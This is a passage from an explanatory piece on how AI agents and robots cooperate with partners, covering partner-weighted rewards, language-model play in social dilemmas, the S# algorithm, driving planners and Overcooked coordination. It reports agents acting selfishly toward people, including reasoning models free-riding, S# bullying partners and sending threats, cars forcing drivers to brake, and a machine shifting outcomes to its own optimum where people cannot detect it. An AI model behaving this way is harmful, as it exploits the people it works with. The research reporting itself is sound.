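(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × partner's^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where "own" and "partner's" are the rewards each agent collects from that point on. Using later rewards, rather than those of a single step, matters because two agents seldom score at the same moment. At ρ = 1, the formula is the familiar weighted sum, with w = (1 − α) ÷ α. If ρ is below 1, the effective partner weight also depends on who is ahead:

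w = (1 − α) ÷ α × (own ÷ partner's)^(1 − ρ).

The Cleanup agents had α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, w is about 2.3 when both agents expect the same reward, 1.3 when the partner expects twice as much, and 4.1 when the partner expects half as much. An agent therefore gives more weight to a partner that is behind, which discourages it from leaving all the cleaning to its partner.

A weight of 2.3 is above the maximum w of 1 that Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend for complicated games. In further runs, lowering α (and so raising w) at first made agents clean more and share the work more evenly, but very small values of α made the division of points and work much less equal. Changing ρ to strengthen fairness spread points and cleaning more evenly but hardly changed how much cleaning the pair did.

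The large gain from combining the two terms comes with two qualifications. The researchers searched for good values of α and ρ in each game, which gave their method two extra settings to tune. The Harvest comparison also used a single random seed, so its smaller differences may not be reliable. In that game, the two selfish agents' combined total rose early in training and later fell, because their final policies stripped the field of apples.

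Adding only an inequality penalty was less effective. The penalty lowers an agent's score when its partner has recently earned more or less than it has. In Harvest, agents with this penalty earned less than purely selfish ones. Two agents that both overpick can earn the same amount, so the penalty does little to discourage overpicking.

Another approach changes the partner's reward. Agents can learn to give each other some of their own reward for useful actions, and in some dilemmas this has led to a nearly optimal division of labour. At the tray, passing would be worthwhile if the receiver gave its partner more than 1 point per pass, and the receiver would still gain if it gave less than 3.

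### Anticipating what the partner will learn

A learning agent can also keep w at zero but compute its update differently. An ordinary learner calculates how changing its own policy would affect its reward if its partner's policy stayed the same. A learning-aware agent also calculates how the change would alter its partner's next update, and how that update would affect its own reward. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 as "learning with opponent-learning awareness".

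The second calculation makes no difference at the tray if the agents treat every round separately. Whatever the first agent does, the partner loses 1 point by passing, so the first agent cannot make the partner's updates favour passing.

Letting agents respond to the previous round can help. Suppose an agent passes with probability x after its partner has passed and with probability y after its partner hasn't. The partner gives up 1 point now by passing and gains an average of 3(x − y) points in the next round. If x − y is greater than 1/3, the partner's updates favour passing.

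An ordinary learner would tend to lower x, because it loses a point each time it passes. A learning-aware agent has a reason to keep x high and y low, because its partner will then learn to pass, and each of the partner's passes earns the agent 3 points. Foerster and colleagues found that two learning-aware agents learned tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and so cooperated, while independent learners did not.

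The method depends on a reasonable model of how the partner learns. That is easy to provide when the partner runs the same program, but people don't adjust their behaviour by a known formula.

### Language models that reason at length

Agents based on language models can play a game without practising it. They read a description of the rules and choose a move, and many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning first. Experiments from 2025 suggest that this reasoning often makes them less cooperative.

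Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested GPT-4o in a single round of a four-player public goods game. The game doubled contributions and split them equally, so each contributed point returned half a point to the contributor. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it worked through 15 reasoning steps before answering. Having the model reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

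GPT-4o generated the reasoning steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The steps may therefore have changed the goal as well as the amount of reasoning.

Li and Shirado then compared models from four companies with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials per game.

| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
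|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell in every row, but by very different amounts. Claude still cooperated more than 90% of the time with extended thinking, so reasoning at length doesn't have to lead to selfish choices. DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without extended thinking. How a company trains a model seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons.

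Li and Shirado tested how this affects joint performance by having GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. The same happens in the effort game, where a self-maximiser outscores a cooperative partner but lowers the total.

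The agents also influenced each other. In groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, GPT-4o began by contributing 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, but the overall contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%, so the selfish o1 agents had the stronger influence.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a game with punishment. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy had 20 tokens to contribute or keep. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6. Each round, an agent could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another, or one where they could not. The four models without built-in reasoning contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models 5.4 to 12.6.

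OpenAI's o3-mini, which has three settings for how much it reasons, was an exception. It contributed more at the higher settings, but its earnings fell. An agent earns 40 tokens per round if nobody contributes or punishes, and each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total. The table compares the earnings these figures imply with the actual earnings.

| Model | Average contribution | Implied earnings without punishment | Actual earnings |
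|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 |

Punishment probably explains the shortfall. One token spent on punishment takes three from its target, so the group loses four, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. At the high setting, o3-mini used 0.88 punishments for every reward, compared with 0.22 at the low setting. It earned less than it would have if all seven agents had contributed nothing and never punished or rewarded each other. Contributions are therefore a poor substitute for earnings when measuring joint performance.

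The models in these two experiments all date from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-5.2's cooperative opening moves against people suggest that newer models may behave differently. Instructions can also override an agent's default behaviour, as they did when Wang and colleagues gave one model three different characters.

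## Can a robot that values only its own payoff still cooperate?

The strongest objection to the argument so far is that a self-maximising robot may not need a partner weight to treat its partner well. If the robot and a person will work together again, her future behaviour affects the robot's future payoffs. A robot that plans far enough ahead would then help her now so that she keeps helping it later, even with w at zero.

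### The value of the next round

In the effort game, the robot gets 2 points per round if it and the person both cooperate, 2.5 if only the person does, and 1.5 if neither does. Suppose the person plays grim trigger, which means she cooperates until the robot is first selfish, then is selfish in every later round. If the robot turns selfish, it gains 0.5 points in that round and loses 0.5 points in every later one.

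Let δ be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that there will be a next round at all. Points two rounds ahead count for δ², and so on, so the robot's future loss is

0.5 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.5 × δ ÷ (1 − δ).

This is at least as large as the immediate gain of 0.5 when δ is at least 0.5, so the robot does at least as well by cooperating if the next round counts for at least half as much as the present one. If δ is the chance of another round, the pair needs to play only two rounds on average.

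For any game of this kind, the threshold is the gain from one selfish round divided by the difference between the one-off selfish payoff and the payoff when both players are selfish. Here that is (2.5 − 2) ÷ (2.5 − 1.5) = 0.5. Anwar and Georgalos calculate a threshold of 0.35 for their prisoner's dilemma, far below the 0.8 probability that each of their games continued.

Some evidence suggests that selfish algorithms respond to these incentives. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared learning algorithms with people in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same factors largely determined how often each cooperated, but the algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperation was very risky or not worthwhile. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), people played against algorithms, and a theoretical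 threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when the algorithm maximised its own profit.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the robot and the person will meet again and neither can know which meeting is the last. A robot that knows it is in the final round loses nothing by being selfish. A person who foresees this has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

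The person also has to notice selfishness and respond to it. Suppose that when the robot turns selfish, there is a probability q that she responds from the next round on, and otherwise she never does. The threshold for δ becomes 0.5 ÷ q. If q is 0.75, the robot will cooperate only if the next round counts for at least two thirds as much as the present one. If q is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and a robot that discounts the future at all will be selfish.

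Anwar and Georgalos found that when a partner defected, players carried out only about half of the punishments they had threatened. With the payoffs in that game, a response rate of one half would raise the threshold from 0.35 to 0.70, so cooperating would still be the robot's best choice, but in the effort game it wouldn't be. If the person cooperates whatever happens, as many people seemed to do with the AI in that experiment, a far-sighted robot does best for itself by taking 2.5 points every round, which lowers the pair's joint payoff.

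Finally, the robot needs to predict correctly how the person will respond, and she needs to predict the robot's behaviour reasonably well. Even if both are patient, it is also an equilibrium for them to be selfish in every round. Without chat, an estimated 40% of the people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment always defected, even though the AI opened by cooperating.

Patience can also support unequal bargains. Suppose the robot makes an effort of 1.5 on condition that the person makes an effort of 1.9. The robot gets about 2.28 points per round and the person gets about 1.60, slightly more than she would get if both were selfish. If δ is at least 0.81 and any breach would end cooperation for good, neither gains by backing out. A self-maximising robot prefers this bargain to one that gives each of them 2 points, although their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3.87. A robot that values future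 payoffs has a reason to keep the person cooperating, but it may be able to do so by giving her much less than an equal share.

### How S# chooses a strategy

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) built an algorithm called S# for repeated games in which the players' interests partly conflict. S# judges its options by the payoff they might bring it, so it is a good test of whether a machine with no regard for its partner can cooperate with people.

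S# first computes a set of candidate strategies from the rules of the game. These include joint plans that maximise a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs, using several different weights. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two cooperators might get 3 points each, two defectors 1 each, and a lone defector 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. If S# weights its own payoff heavily, the resulting plan gives it 5 and its partner nothing, while equal weights give each player 3. S# also considers alternating between two plans. Alternating between these two would give it an average of 4 points and its partner 1.5.

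S# keeps five of these compromises, ranging from equal to very unequal, and turns each into two strategies. One plays S#'s part of the plan. The other also punishes a partner that departs from the plan, and stops once the partner has lost more than it gained by departing. Like grim trigger, this makes following the plan the partner's best choice, but it also lets the two players return to the plan after the punishment. S# has three further strategies, including one that learns the best reply to the partner's past behaviour.

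S# uses partner weights to help generate candidate strategies, but not to choose between them. It chooses using an aspiration level, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It discards every strategy that could not reach this level even if all went well, picks one of the rest, follows it for some rounds, and then moves the aspiration level towards the payoff it received.

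Suppose the aspiration level is 4, and each update keeps 80% of the old level and adds 20% of the recent average payoff. S# considers the unequal plan, which earns it 4 points, but not the equal plan, which earns it 3. If the partner refuses and both defect for 1 point each, the level drops to 3.4 after one update and 2.92 after the next, and only then does S# consider the equal plan.

Crandall and colleagues saw this sequence when two copies of the algorithm played Chicken, a game in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but both do badly if both stand firm. The copies first tried to bully each other and turned to fair strategies when that failed. Against a simpler learning algorithm that gave in, bullying worked and the algorithm kept doing it.

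The last component is signalling. Before each round, the players can exchange messages from a fixed list. S# bases its messages on the strategy it is following. It proposes a plan, warns that it will punish the partner for departing from it, and announces when the punishment is over. When choosing a strategy, S# prefers those that fit the partner's latest proposal, if any of them meet its aspiration level. It gives less weight to proposals from a partner that often breaks them.

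### What messages added

The version of the algorithm without messages is called S++. Crandall and colleagues compared it with 24 other algorithms across a large collection of two-player games, and it was the only one that performed at or near the top on every measure. It was much less successful with people. In four repeated games of at least 50 rounds, S++ and its human partners reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, though pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either.

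In the main experiment on messages, 66 people played three games, including Chicken and a prisoner's dilemma, with each other and with S#. They played through a computer that hid who their partner was. Messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many people could not tell S# from a human player, although S# sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise than people did.

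Two copies of S# cooperated more than any pair that included a person. Crandall and colleagues attribute much of this to loyalty and honesty. Once cooperation was established, S# seldom broke it off, and it usually did what it had proposed. Many people broke off cooperation that was working, which nearly always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizeable share broke their word. The researchers estimate that pairs of people would have done almost as well as pairs of S# if they had been consistently loyal and honest.

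These results are good evidence for the objection. An algorithm that ignored its partner's payoffs cooperated with people about as well as people did with each other, and it kept its promises because doing so served its strategy. But the players met repeatedly, could see each other's choices and, in the successful condition, could tell each other what they planned to do. Hiding the partner's identity also removed any tendency for people to cooperate less because their partner was a machine.

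### The Block Dilemma

In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Tim Whiting and colleagues (2020) tested S# in a richer game, the Block Dilemma. The three square blocks form the most valuable set, and the most profitable fair arrangement is for the players to take turns collecting them while the other collects the triangles. This is risky because a player who gives up the squares in one round has to trust the other to do the same in the next. The players can instead choose sets of similar value within each round, which Whiting and colleagues call "aloof cooperation". This earns them less but requires little trust.

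Twenty pairs of people first played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be. The ten pairs who could talk freely earned an average of $1.08 per person per round, and the ten who couldn't communicate earned $0.67. Most silent pairs cooperated, but always in the aloof way, and none took turns with the squares.

One talking pair illustrated the repeated-game argument. After the two had discussed taking turns, the first player kept the squares for three more rounds because he thought choosing first let him bully his partner. His partner wondered aloud about retaliating and did so in round 6, leaving both without a valid set. The first player let his partner have the squares in round 7, and they alternated from then on.

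Pairs of software agents running S# often learned to take turns, even without messages, and almost never settled on aloof cooperation. They were slower than people to settle down, and one agent more often bullied the other out of the squares.

Whiting and colleagues then had 45 people play against a physical robot arm controlled by S#. The robot could state its plans and what it expected of the person, and show emotion through speech and an animated face. The researchers switched each kind of signal on or off. People could speak to the robot throughout, using a set list of phrases.

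| Pair | Communication | Person's earnings per round | Partner's earnings per round | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Free conversation | $1.08 | $1.08 | $2.16 |
| Two people | None | $0.67 | $0.67 | $1.34 |
| Person and robot | Robot states its plans | $0.76 | $1.04 | $1.80 |
| Person and robot | Robot doesn't state its plans | $0.46 | $0.76 | $1.22 |

The last row includes people who saw the robot's emotional signals. When the robot gave no signals of either kind, the pairs cooperated in only about 25% of rounds, and three of 12 people took turns with it for two rounds in a row. In many of the other rounds, both the person and the robot lost money. Emotional signals alone more than doubled the rate of cooperation, even though they conveyed no plan.

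A dislike of machines could have caused these failures, so Whiting and colleagues ran a further test. Ten people played in silence against someone they believed was another participant, but who was playing the moves chosen by S#. The results were similar to those with the silent robot. There was significantly more fighting than between two ordinary people, and people earned only about half as much as they did with an ordinary human partner. S# earned about as much as a human partner would have, because it won the squares so often. The size of these effects is uncertain because the test involved so few people and only one game, but the strategy seems to have been the main cause, rather than the robot's appearance.

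Whiting and colleagues argue that the problem arose because S# pursued high payoffs while people also weighed risk and fairness. Aloof cooperation, the one arrangement that silent people tend to find, fell short of the algorithm's initial aspiration level, so S# ruled it out. It instead tried to take turns or to keep the squares for itself, and people who could not tell which it was doing often resisted. Even when it stated its plans, the robot proposed keeping the squares permanently in 12 of 22 games, compared with four for the people. People also contributed to the problem. Two who had proposed to the silent robot that they take turns then refused to give up the squares when its turn came.

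A partner weight would probably have solved only part of this problem. The pair earns the same total whether one player always takes the squares and the other gets the triangles or they take turns, so a robot with w = 1 would have no preference between the two. It would rank aloof cooperation below both. But it would have little reason to fight over the squares, because a fight costs both players money and the robot could preserve the total by giving way. To find the safe arrangement immediately, it would have needed a better forecast of what a silent person is willing to risk.

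### When a good forecast works against the partner

In the repeated-game argument, the robot avoids acting selfishly because it predicts that the person would respond in ways that reduce its payoff. If it predicts instead that she will give way, the same forecasting ability makes it more likely to act selfishly. Driving is the best-studied case.

Older planners for autonomous cars treat other cars as moving obstacles. Suppose a car could save 4 seconds by merging into a small gap in front of a human driver, who would lose 6 seconds by braking. If the planner assumes that she will keep her speed, it predicts a collision and merges behind her. A planner that predicts she will brake judges the gap safe and merges in front of her, so the pair loses 2 seconds overall. It would merge behind her only if it gave her time more than two thirds of the weight it gives its own.

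The planner that Sadigh and colleagues built calculates, for each manoeuvre it considers, how the human driver would respond if she were looking after her own interests. It then picks the manoeuvre whose predicted response is best for the car. In the lane-change example, the car merges ahead of the person because it expects her to brake, whereas a car that treats her as an obstacle merges behind. It also learned to block two lanes to make a driver move into a third. These tactics came out of the optimisation, which used a model of the driver's preferences learned from data, and were not programmed in.

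Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, explains that the planner's main simplification is to assume that the person takes the car's plan as given and does the best she can, without trying to influence the car. The model therefore excludes a driver who refuses to brake in order to teach the car a lesson. In a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward with this method than when it treated people as obstacles.

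The method has advantages. Cars that always keep out of people's way may never merge, or may get stuck at a four-way stop. Prediction can also produce considerate behaviour. When the car got a higher reward if the person crossed a junction first, it backed up slightly to let her go.

The forecast that people will yield seems sound. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), human drivers gave way at a junction when the autonomous car did not. Repetition gives drivers little protection here, because two drivers seldom meet again and braking is the sensible response at the time. Researchers are still developing planners that use predicted reactions. The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) uses a generative model to predict how other road users would respond to each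 plan, then scores the results for safety and efficiency.

Sun and colleagues kept the predictions but added a courtesy term to the objective. In their simulations, a selfish car turning left at a junction went immediately and forced an oncoming driver to brake, while a car with the courtesy term waited for her to pass. When changing lanes, the car left a larger gap as the weight on courtesy rose, and if the driver behind was going fast enough, it let her pass before merging.

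They also looked for courtesy in human drivers, using 153 lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway. They fitted two cost functions, one with a courtesy term and one without, to 100 of these and tested both on the other 53. The function with the courtesy term matched the drivers' behaviour more closely. Both functions included the driver's own safety, so fear of a crash doesn't easily explain the difference. People apparently leave room for strangers they don't expect to meet again, which a self-maximiser would have no reason to do.

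A machine can also exploit its forecasts in repeated encounters. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had people move a mouse or a finger to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar showed the person's cost, which depended on her action and on a machine's hidden action. The machine had a different cost.

In Chasnov and colleagues' first experiment, with 20 people, the machine kept adjusting its action to lower its immediate cost. The faster it adapted, the better the person did. In the third, with another 20 people, the machine tried slightly different rules for reacting to the person, measured its own cost once the person had adapted to each, and moved towards the rule that gave it the lower cost. This more far-sighted machine was a worse partner, because over repeated trials the outcome shifted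 to its optimum at the person's expense, even though people kept responding as well as they could. People saw only their own costs, so they could not detect what the machine was doing and punish it.

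## Is a shared goal enough if the robot misreads its partner?

The weight a robot gives its partner's payoffs makes no difference in a common-payoff task, but the pair can still do badly if the robot's model of its partner is wrong.

A person and a robot earn 4 points each if they lift the crate together, and the robot should lift if it estimates at least a 3/7 chance, or about 43%, that the person will. If she is certain to lift but the robot puts the chance at 30%, it leaves the crate alone, she tries to lift it by herself, and the pair gets nothing instead of 8 points.

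A wrong prediction of the other player's move does less damage between opponents than between partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, an AI agent plans for the worst case, which gives it 3 points. A mistake by the person can only raise that score, in one case to 7. In the common-payoff game, the agent relies on the person to help it reach the best outcome, worth 8 points. If she makes a mistake, they get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

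### The Overcooked kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make soup. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points. The kitchens are cramped or awkwardly laid out, so the cooks have to coordinate.

Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies settle on habits that suit each other. In one kitchen, for example, the cooks can walk around a central counter equally well in either direction. If both copies learn to walk clockwise, they never collide, and neither learns what to do about a partner who walks the other way. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*,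 point out that most real tasks have several equilibria even when both parties have the same reward. Without some signal, a robot can't know which one its partner will choose.

In that kitchen, the self-trained agents often collided with people until the person gave way. The agent lost points in these collisions too, though the person might well have called it selfish. In another kitchen, the agent used only the top pot. It waited for the person to deliver a soup from that pot while she was filling the bottom one.

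For comparison, Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with a model of human play, built by imitating recorded games between pairs of people. Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-trained agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulations, probably because real people learned the self-trained agents' habits and adjusted.

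A robot's model of its human partner can also hurt performance if the model is wrong. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning agent a model of one simulated person, then paired it with a slightly different simulated person. The agent got stuck in loops and scored very poorly, although the same planner did well when it had the correct model.

### Working with strangers

Overcooked has become the standard test of zero-shot coordination, which is an agent's ability to work with a partner it has never met. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use it for this purpose. Most of the methods train an agent with many kinds of partner. A typical one trains several agents from different random starting points, saves unskilled early versions of each, and uses them all as practice partners for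 a final agent.

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested keeping self-play but varying the kitchen. An agent that meets a new layout in every game can't rely on memorised routes, so it might learn more general ways of sharing the work. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this with computer-generated kitchens in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* and tested the result with 80 people. Their agent had never seen the two test kitchens, but it scored higher with people than ordinary self-play agents and one type of agent trained with varied partners did, though both had practised there. It scored lower than the best existing method, which had also practised there.

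Another approach is to work out the partner's strategy during the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) records games between many software agents, sorts their ways of playing into types, and trains a single agent to respond to each type. During a game, the agent predicts what each type of partner would do next and compares these predictions with the partner's actual move. It gives more weight to the types whose predictions matched best, then plays as it would with the type that has the most weight.

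Suppose there are two types, and each of the partner's moves has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. After ten such moves, the agent is almost certain that its partner is the first type. If the partner then changes strategy, the agent needs ten moves with the reverse probabilities to make the weights equal again. To avoid this, the agent redistributes a small part of the total weight equally among all the types after every move. If that part is 10%, the second type's weight never falls below 5%, and two moves under the new strategy are enough to make it the larger.

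In an experiment with 119 people, this agent achieved significantly higher team scores than two others that had trained with varied partners but didn't sort them into types. But it did worse than a simpler agent in simulations of a kitchen where neither cook could make a soup alone. The researchers think it had practised with so many unhelpful partners that it seldom finished a soup, and so never became very good at the task.

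Zhang and colleagues trained their agent in varied kitchens with varied partners, a combination Jha and colleagues had tried without much success. They also trained it to predict the next state of the kitchen from its own action. That state also depends on what the partner does, so the agent has to form some expectation of its partner's moves. Seventy-three people each played one game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, including four that had trained in the test kitchens, and people rated it the most adaptable.

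The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games where the team scored well. Skilled people may be easier to predict, so this doesn't show that prediction raised the score. Agents without the prediction task scored lower with unfamiliar software partners, which is better evidence that prediction helps.

The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. With an experienced partner, it dropped an onion into the nearest pot and left the partner to add the last onion. With a novice, it used the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. But its internal model captured a partner's general skill more than their specific intentions. These experiments compared different sets of agents in simulated kitchens, so they can't establish which method is best overall or how well any would work on a physical robot.

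### Predicting where the person is going

In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) measured the value of prediction in a simpler task. They had 196 people work with virtual robots to clear five or six targets on a screen as quickly as possible. Either the person or the robot could clear some targets alone, but others required both at once.

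Every robot began with the fastest joint plan, and they differed only in how they responded when the person didn't follow it. The fixed robot carried on with its part unless that became impossible. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a target, and the predictive robot replanned while the person was still moving toward one.

For half the participants, the predictive robot was an "oracle" that received the person's next target as soon as she clicked on it. For the other half, it used Bayes' rule to infer the target from her path, assigning higher probability to targets she was approaching. It inferred the wrong target about 27% of the time.

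| Robot | Time saved per trial, compared with fixed | Extra solo targets cleared by the robot, out of 39 | How often both parties went for the same solo target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | – | – | 18.1% |
| Reactive | 0.5 seconds | 1.2 | 14.6% |
| Predictive, inferring the target | 1.0 seconds | 5.2 | 8.6% |
| Predictive, oracle | 1.2 seconds | 3.5 | 1.5% |

All the robots had the same goal, so the differences came from what information they had about the person and when they had it. The savings look small because the trials were short, with people completing 45 in about 15 minutes. A robot that guessed wrong more than a quarter of the time still achieved most of the possible saving, because it kept updating its guess and could correct its plan before much time had passed. It also cleared more solo targets than the oracle, perhaps because wrong guesses sent it to targets that the person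 would otherwise have taken.

People preferred the predictive robots and rated them as more capable, trustworthy and perceptive. Liu and colleagues caution that prediction may not help everywhere. For instance, workers may prefer a robot that takes the lead when a factory schedules the work in advance.

### A person who partly adapts

A teammate model also has to account for how the person's behavior will change as she learns about the robot. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* studies this in the table-clearing task, where the shared reward is the number of objects that end up in the bins. The robot can't lift the farther bottle while the bottle is full of water, and it may knock a bin off the table when it reaches for the nearer bottle. The person doesn't know either of these things at first.

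| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, she only clears cups. In the researchers' model, each time she sees what happens after a robot action, she has a 90% chance of learning the best response to that action, but she learns nothing about the robot's other actions. An earlier model assumed that she might learn the best response to every action at once.

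The two models lead to different plans for a three-round task. Under the earlier model, the robot should start with the nearer bottle and then try both bottles in the next two rounds. The expected total is 1 + 3.6 + 3.96, or 8.56 objects. But if the person doesn't learn to empty a bottle from seeing a bin fall, the second round yields nothing and the third yields 3.6, for a total of 4.6.

A robot that expects partial learning tries both bottles from the start. The attempt fails in the first round but shows the person what she needs to do, and the expected total is 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56. Someone who saw only the first round would probably call this robot the worse teammate.

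In an experiment with 60 people, teams with this robot earned 42% more than those with the earlier model when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked people what they had learned and told the robot. People did not behave exactly as the model predicted. After the first failure, 73% emptied the bottle in the next round, not the predicted 90%, and a few had emptied it before they had any reason to. In simulations the advantage shrank over many rounds, because the person eventually learned the right response under either plan.

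People can also fail to look ahead. Dragan describes a robot that hands objects to people, who tend to take them with whatever grip is most comfortable at that moment. They may then have to twist an arm or change their grip to put the object on a shelf. A robot that predicts this can hold out a mug so that the comfortable grip also works for putting it on the shelf.

The robot may not know how willing a particular person is to change her plan. In one experiment that Nikolaidis and colleagues describe, a person used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles, while the robot had reason to fetch the other one first. The arm began by moving straight ahead, between the two. The robot then led the person to the better bottle if she changed direction to follow it, but gave in if she insisted on her own choice. Teams did better with this robot than with one that always followed the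 person, and people trusted the two robots to a similar degree. A robot that always went to the better bottle performed best, but people trusted it less.

In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), a robot estimated how likely a person was to accept its corrections. The person steered the robot across a simulated frozen lake, and both could be wrong about which squares were slippery. The robot could carry out the person's command, refuse it or take over, and it updated its estimate each time the person accepted or opposed what it did. This approach improved both team performance and trust.

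### When the score leaves something out

These tasks use the official score to represent everything both parties want. A person may also want to avoid collisions, do a particular job or work at a comfortable pace. If so, the payoff only appears to be shared, and a robot that maximises the score ignores a part of the person's payoff that it has no information about.

Suppose a person and a robot playing a game can make ten soups if the robot does all the deliveries, but only nine if the person does. Each soup earns both of them 20 points, so each officially scores 200 in the first case and 180 in the second. But the person likes delivering soup, and each delivery is worth an extra 5 points to her.

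| Who delivers | Robot's payoff | Person's official payoff | Person's full payoff | Sum of full payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Person | 180 | 180 | 225 | 405 |

The robot does the deliveries and gets the higher score, but the pair ends up 5 points worse off than if the person had delivered. Giving the person's payoff a weight w doesn't fix this as long as the robot mistakes the official score for her whole payoff. It compares 200 + 200w for doing the deliveries with 180 + 180w for letting her do them, and the first is larger for any positive w. If it knew about her preference for delivering, the second value would be 180 + 225w, and it would let her deliver only if w exceeded 0.8.

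There is some evidence that people do have such preferences. In the experiment by Jha and colleagues, people rated the agents trained in many kitchens higher than the agent that scored best with them. They found the preferred agents more adaptable and less frustrating, and the version without extra practice in the test kitchens collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person can lower the score if that person's strategy is poor. People may have been willing to give up some points for a partner that stayed out of their way, but the researchers did not ask them how many.

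*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports another Overcooked experiment, in which people working with an AI agent seemed more inclined to deliver dishes than to put onions in the pot. The team's score stayed the same as the division of work shifted. People may have enjoyed delivering, or they may just have been filling the role the agent left open, and the score doesn't show which.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) builds hidden preferences into training. The agent maximises the official score while its practice partner maximises a hidden reward, which may depend on things such as handling certain objects or delivering soups. With a suitable hidden reward, the partner can reproduce any human strategy that is consistent and doesn't adapt to the agent. A few features are often enough to describe people's preferences in Overcooked, so a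 designer can generate many plausible partners by varying those features. This training prepares the agent for people who want things other than the official score, but the agent still gives those things no weight. In the example above, it would expect the person to head for the serving counter but would still try to maximise the score.

### Inferring what a partner values

To take a hidden preference into account, a robot first has to detect it. Dragan describes a common method, which assumes that people are more likely to choose actions that they value more. The probability of an action is proportional to

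exp(β × value of the action to the person),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. The robot starts with several hypotheses about what she values and uses Bayes' rule to update them after each action.

Suppose a soup is ready and the robot is closer to it, so the team would lose 2 points if the person fetched it. If she cares only about the score, fetching the soup is worth −2 to her. If she also values making a delivery at 5 points, it is worth +3. With β = 1, she would fetch it 12% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. A robot that initially considered both cases equally likely and then saw her fetch the soup would put the probability that she likes delivering at 89%.

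It would be wrong if she hadn't noticed that the robot was closer, or didn't trust it to deliver. The robot can reduce this risk by using other evidence. Dragan suggests learning from spoken orders, physical corrections to the robot's movements, and the reward a designer wrote, which the robot should treat as evidence of what people want rather than as definitive. People who know that a robot is learning from them may also act differently to teach it.

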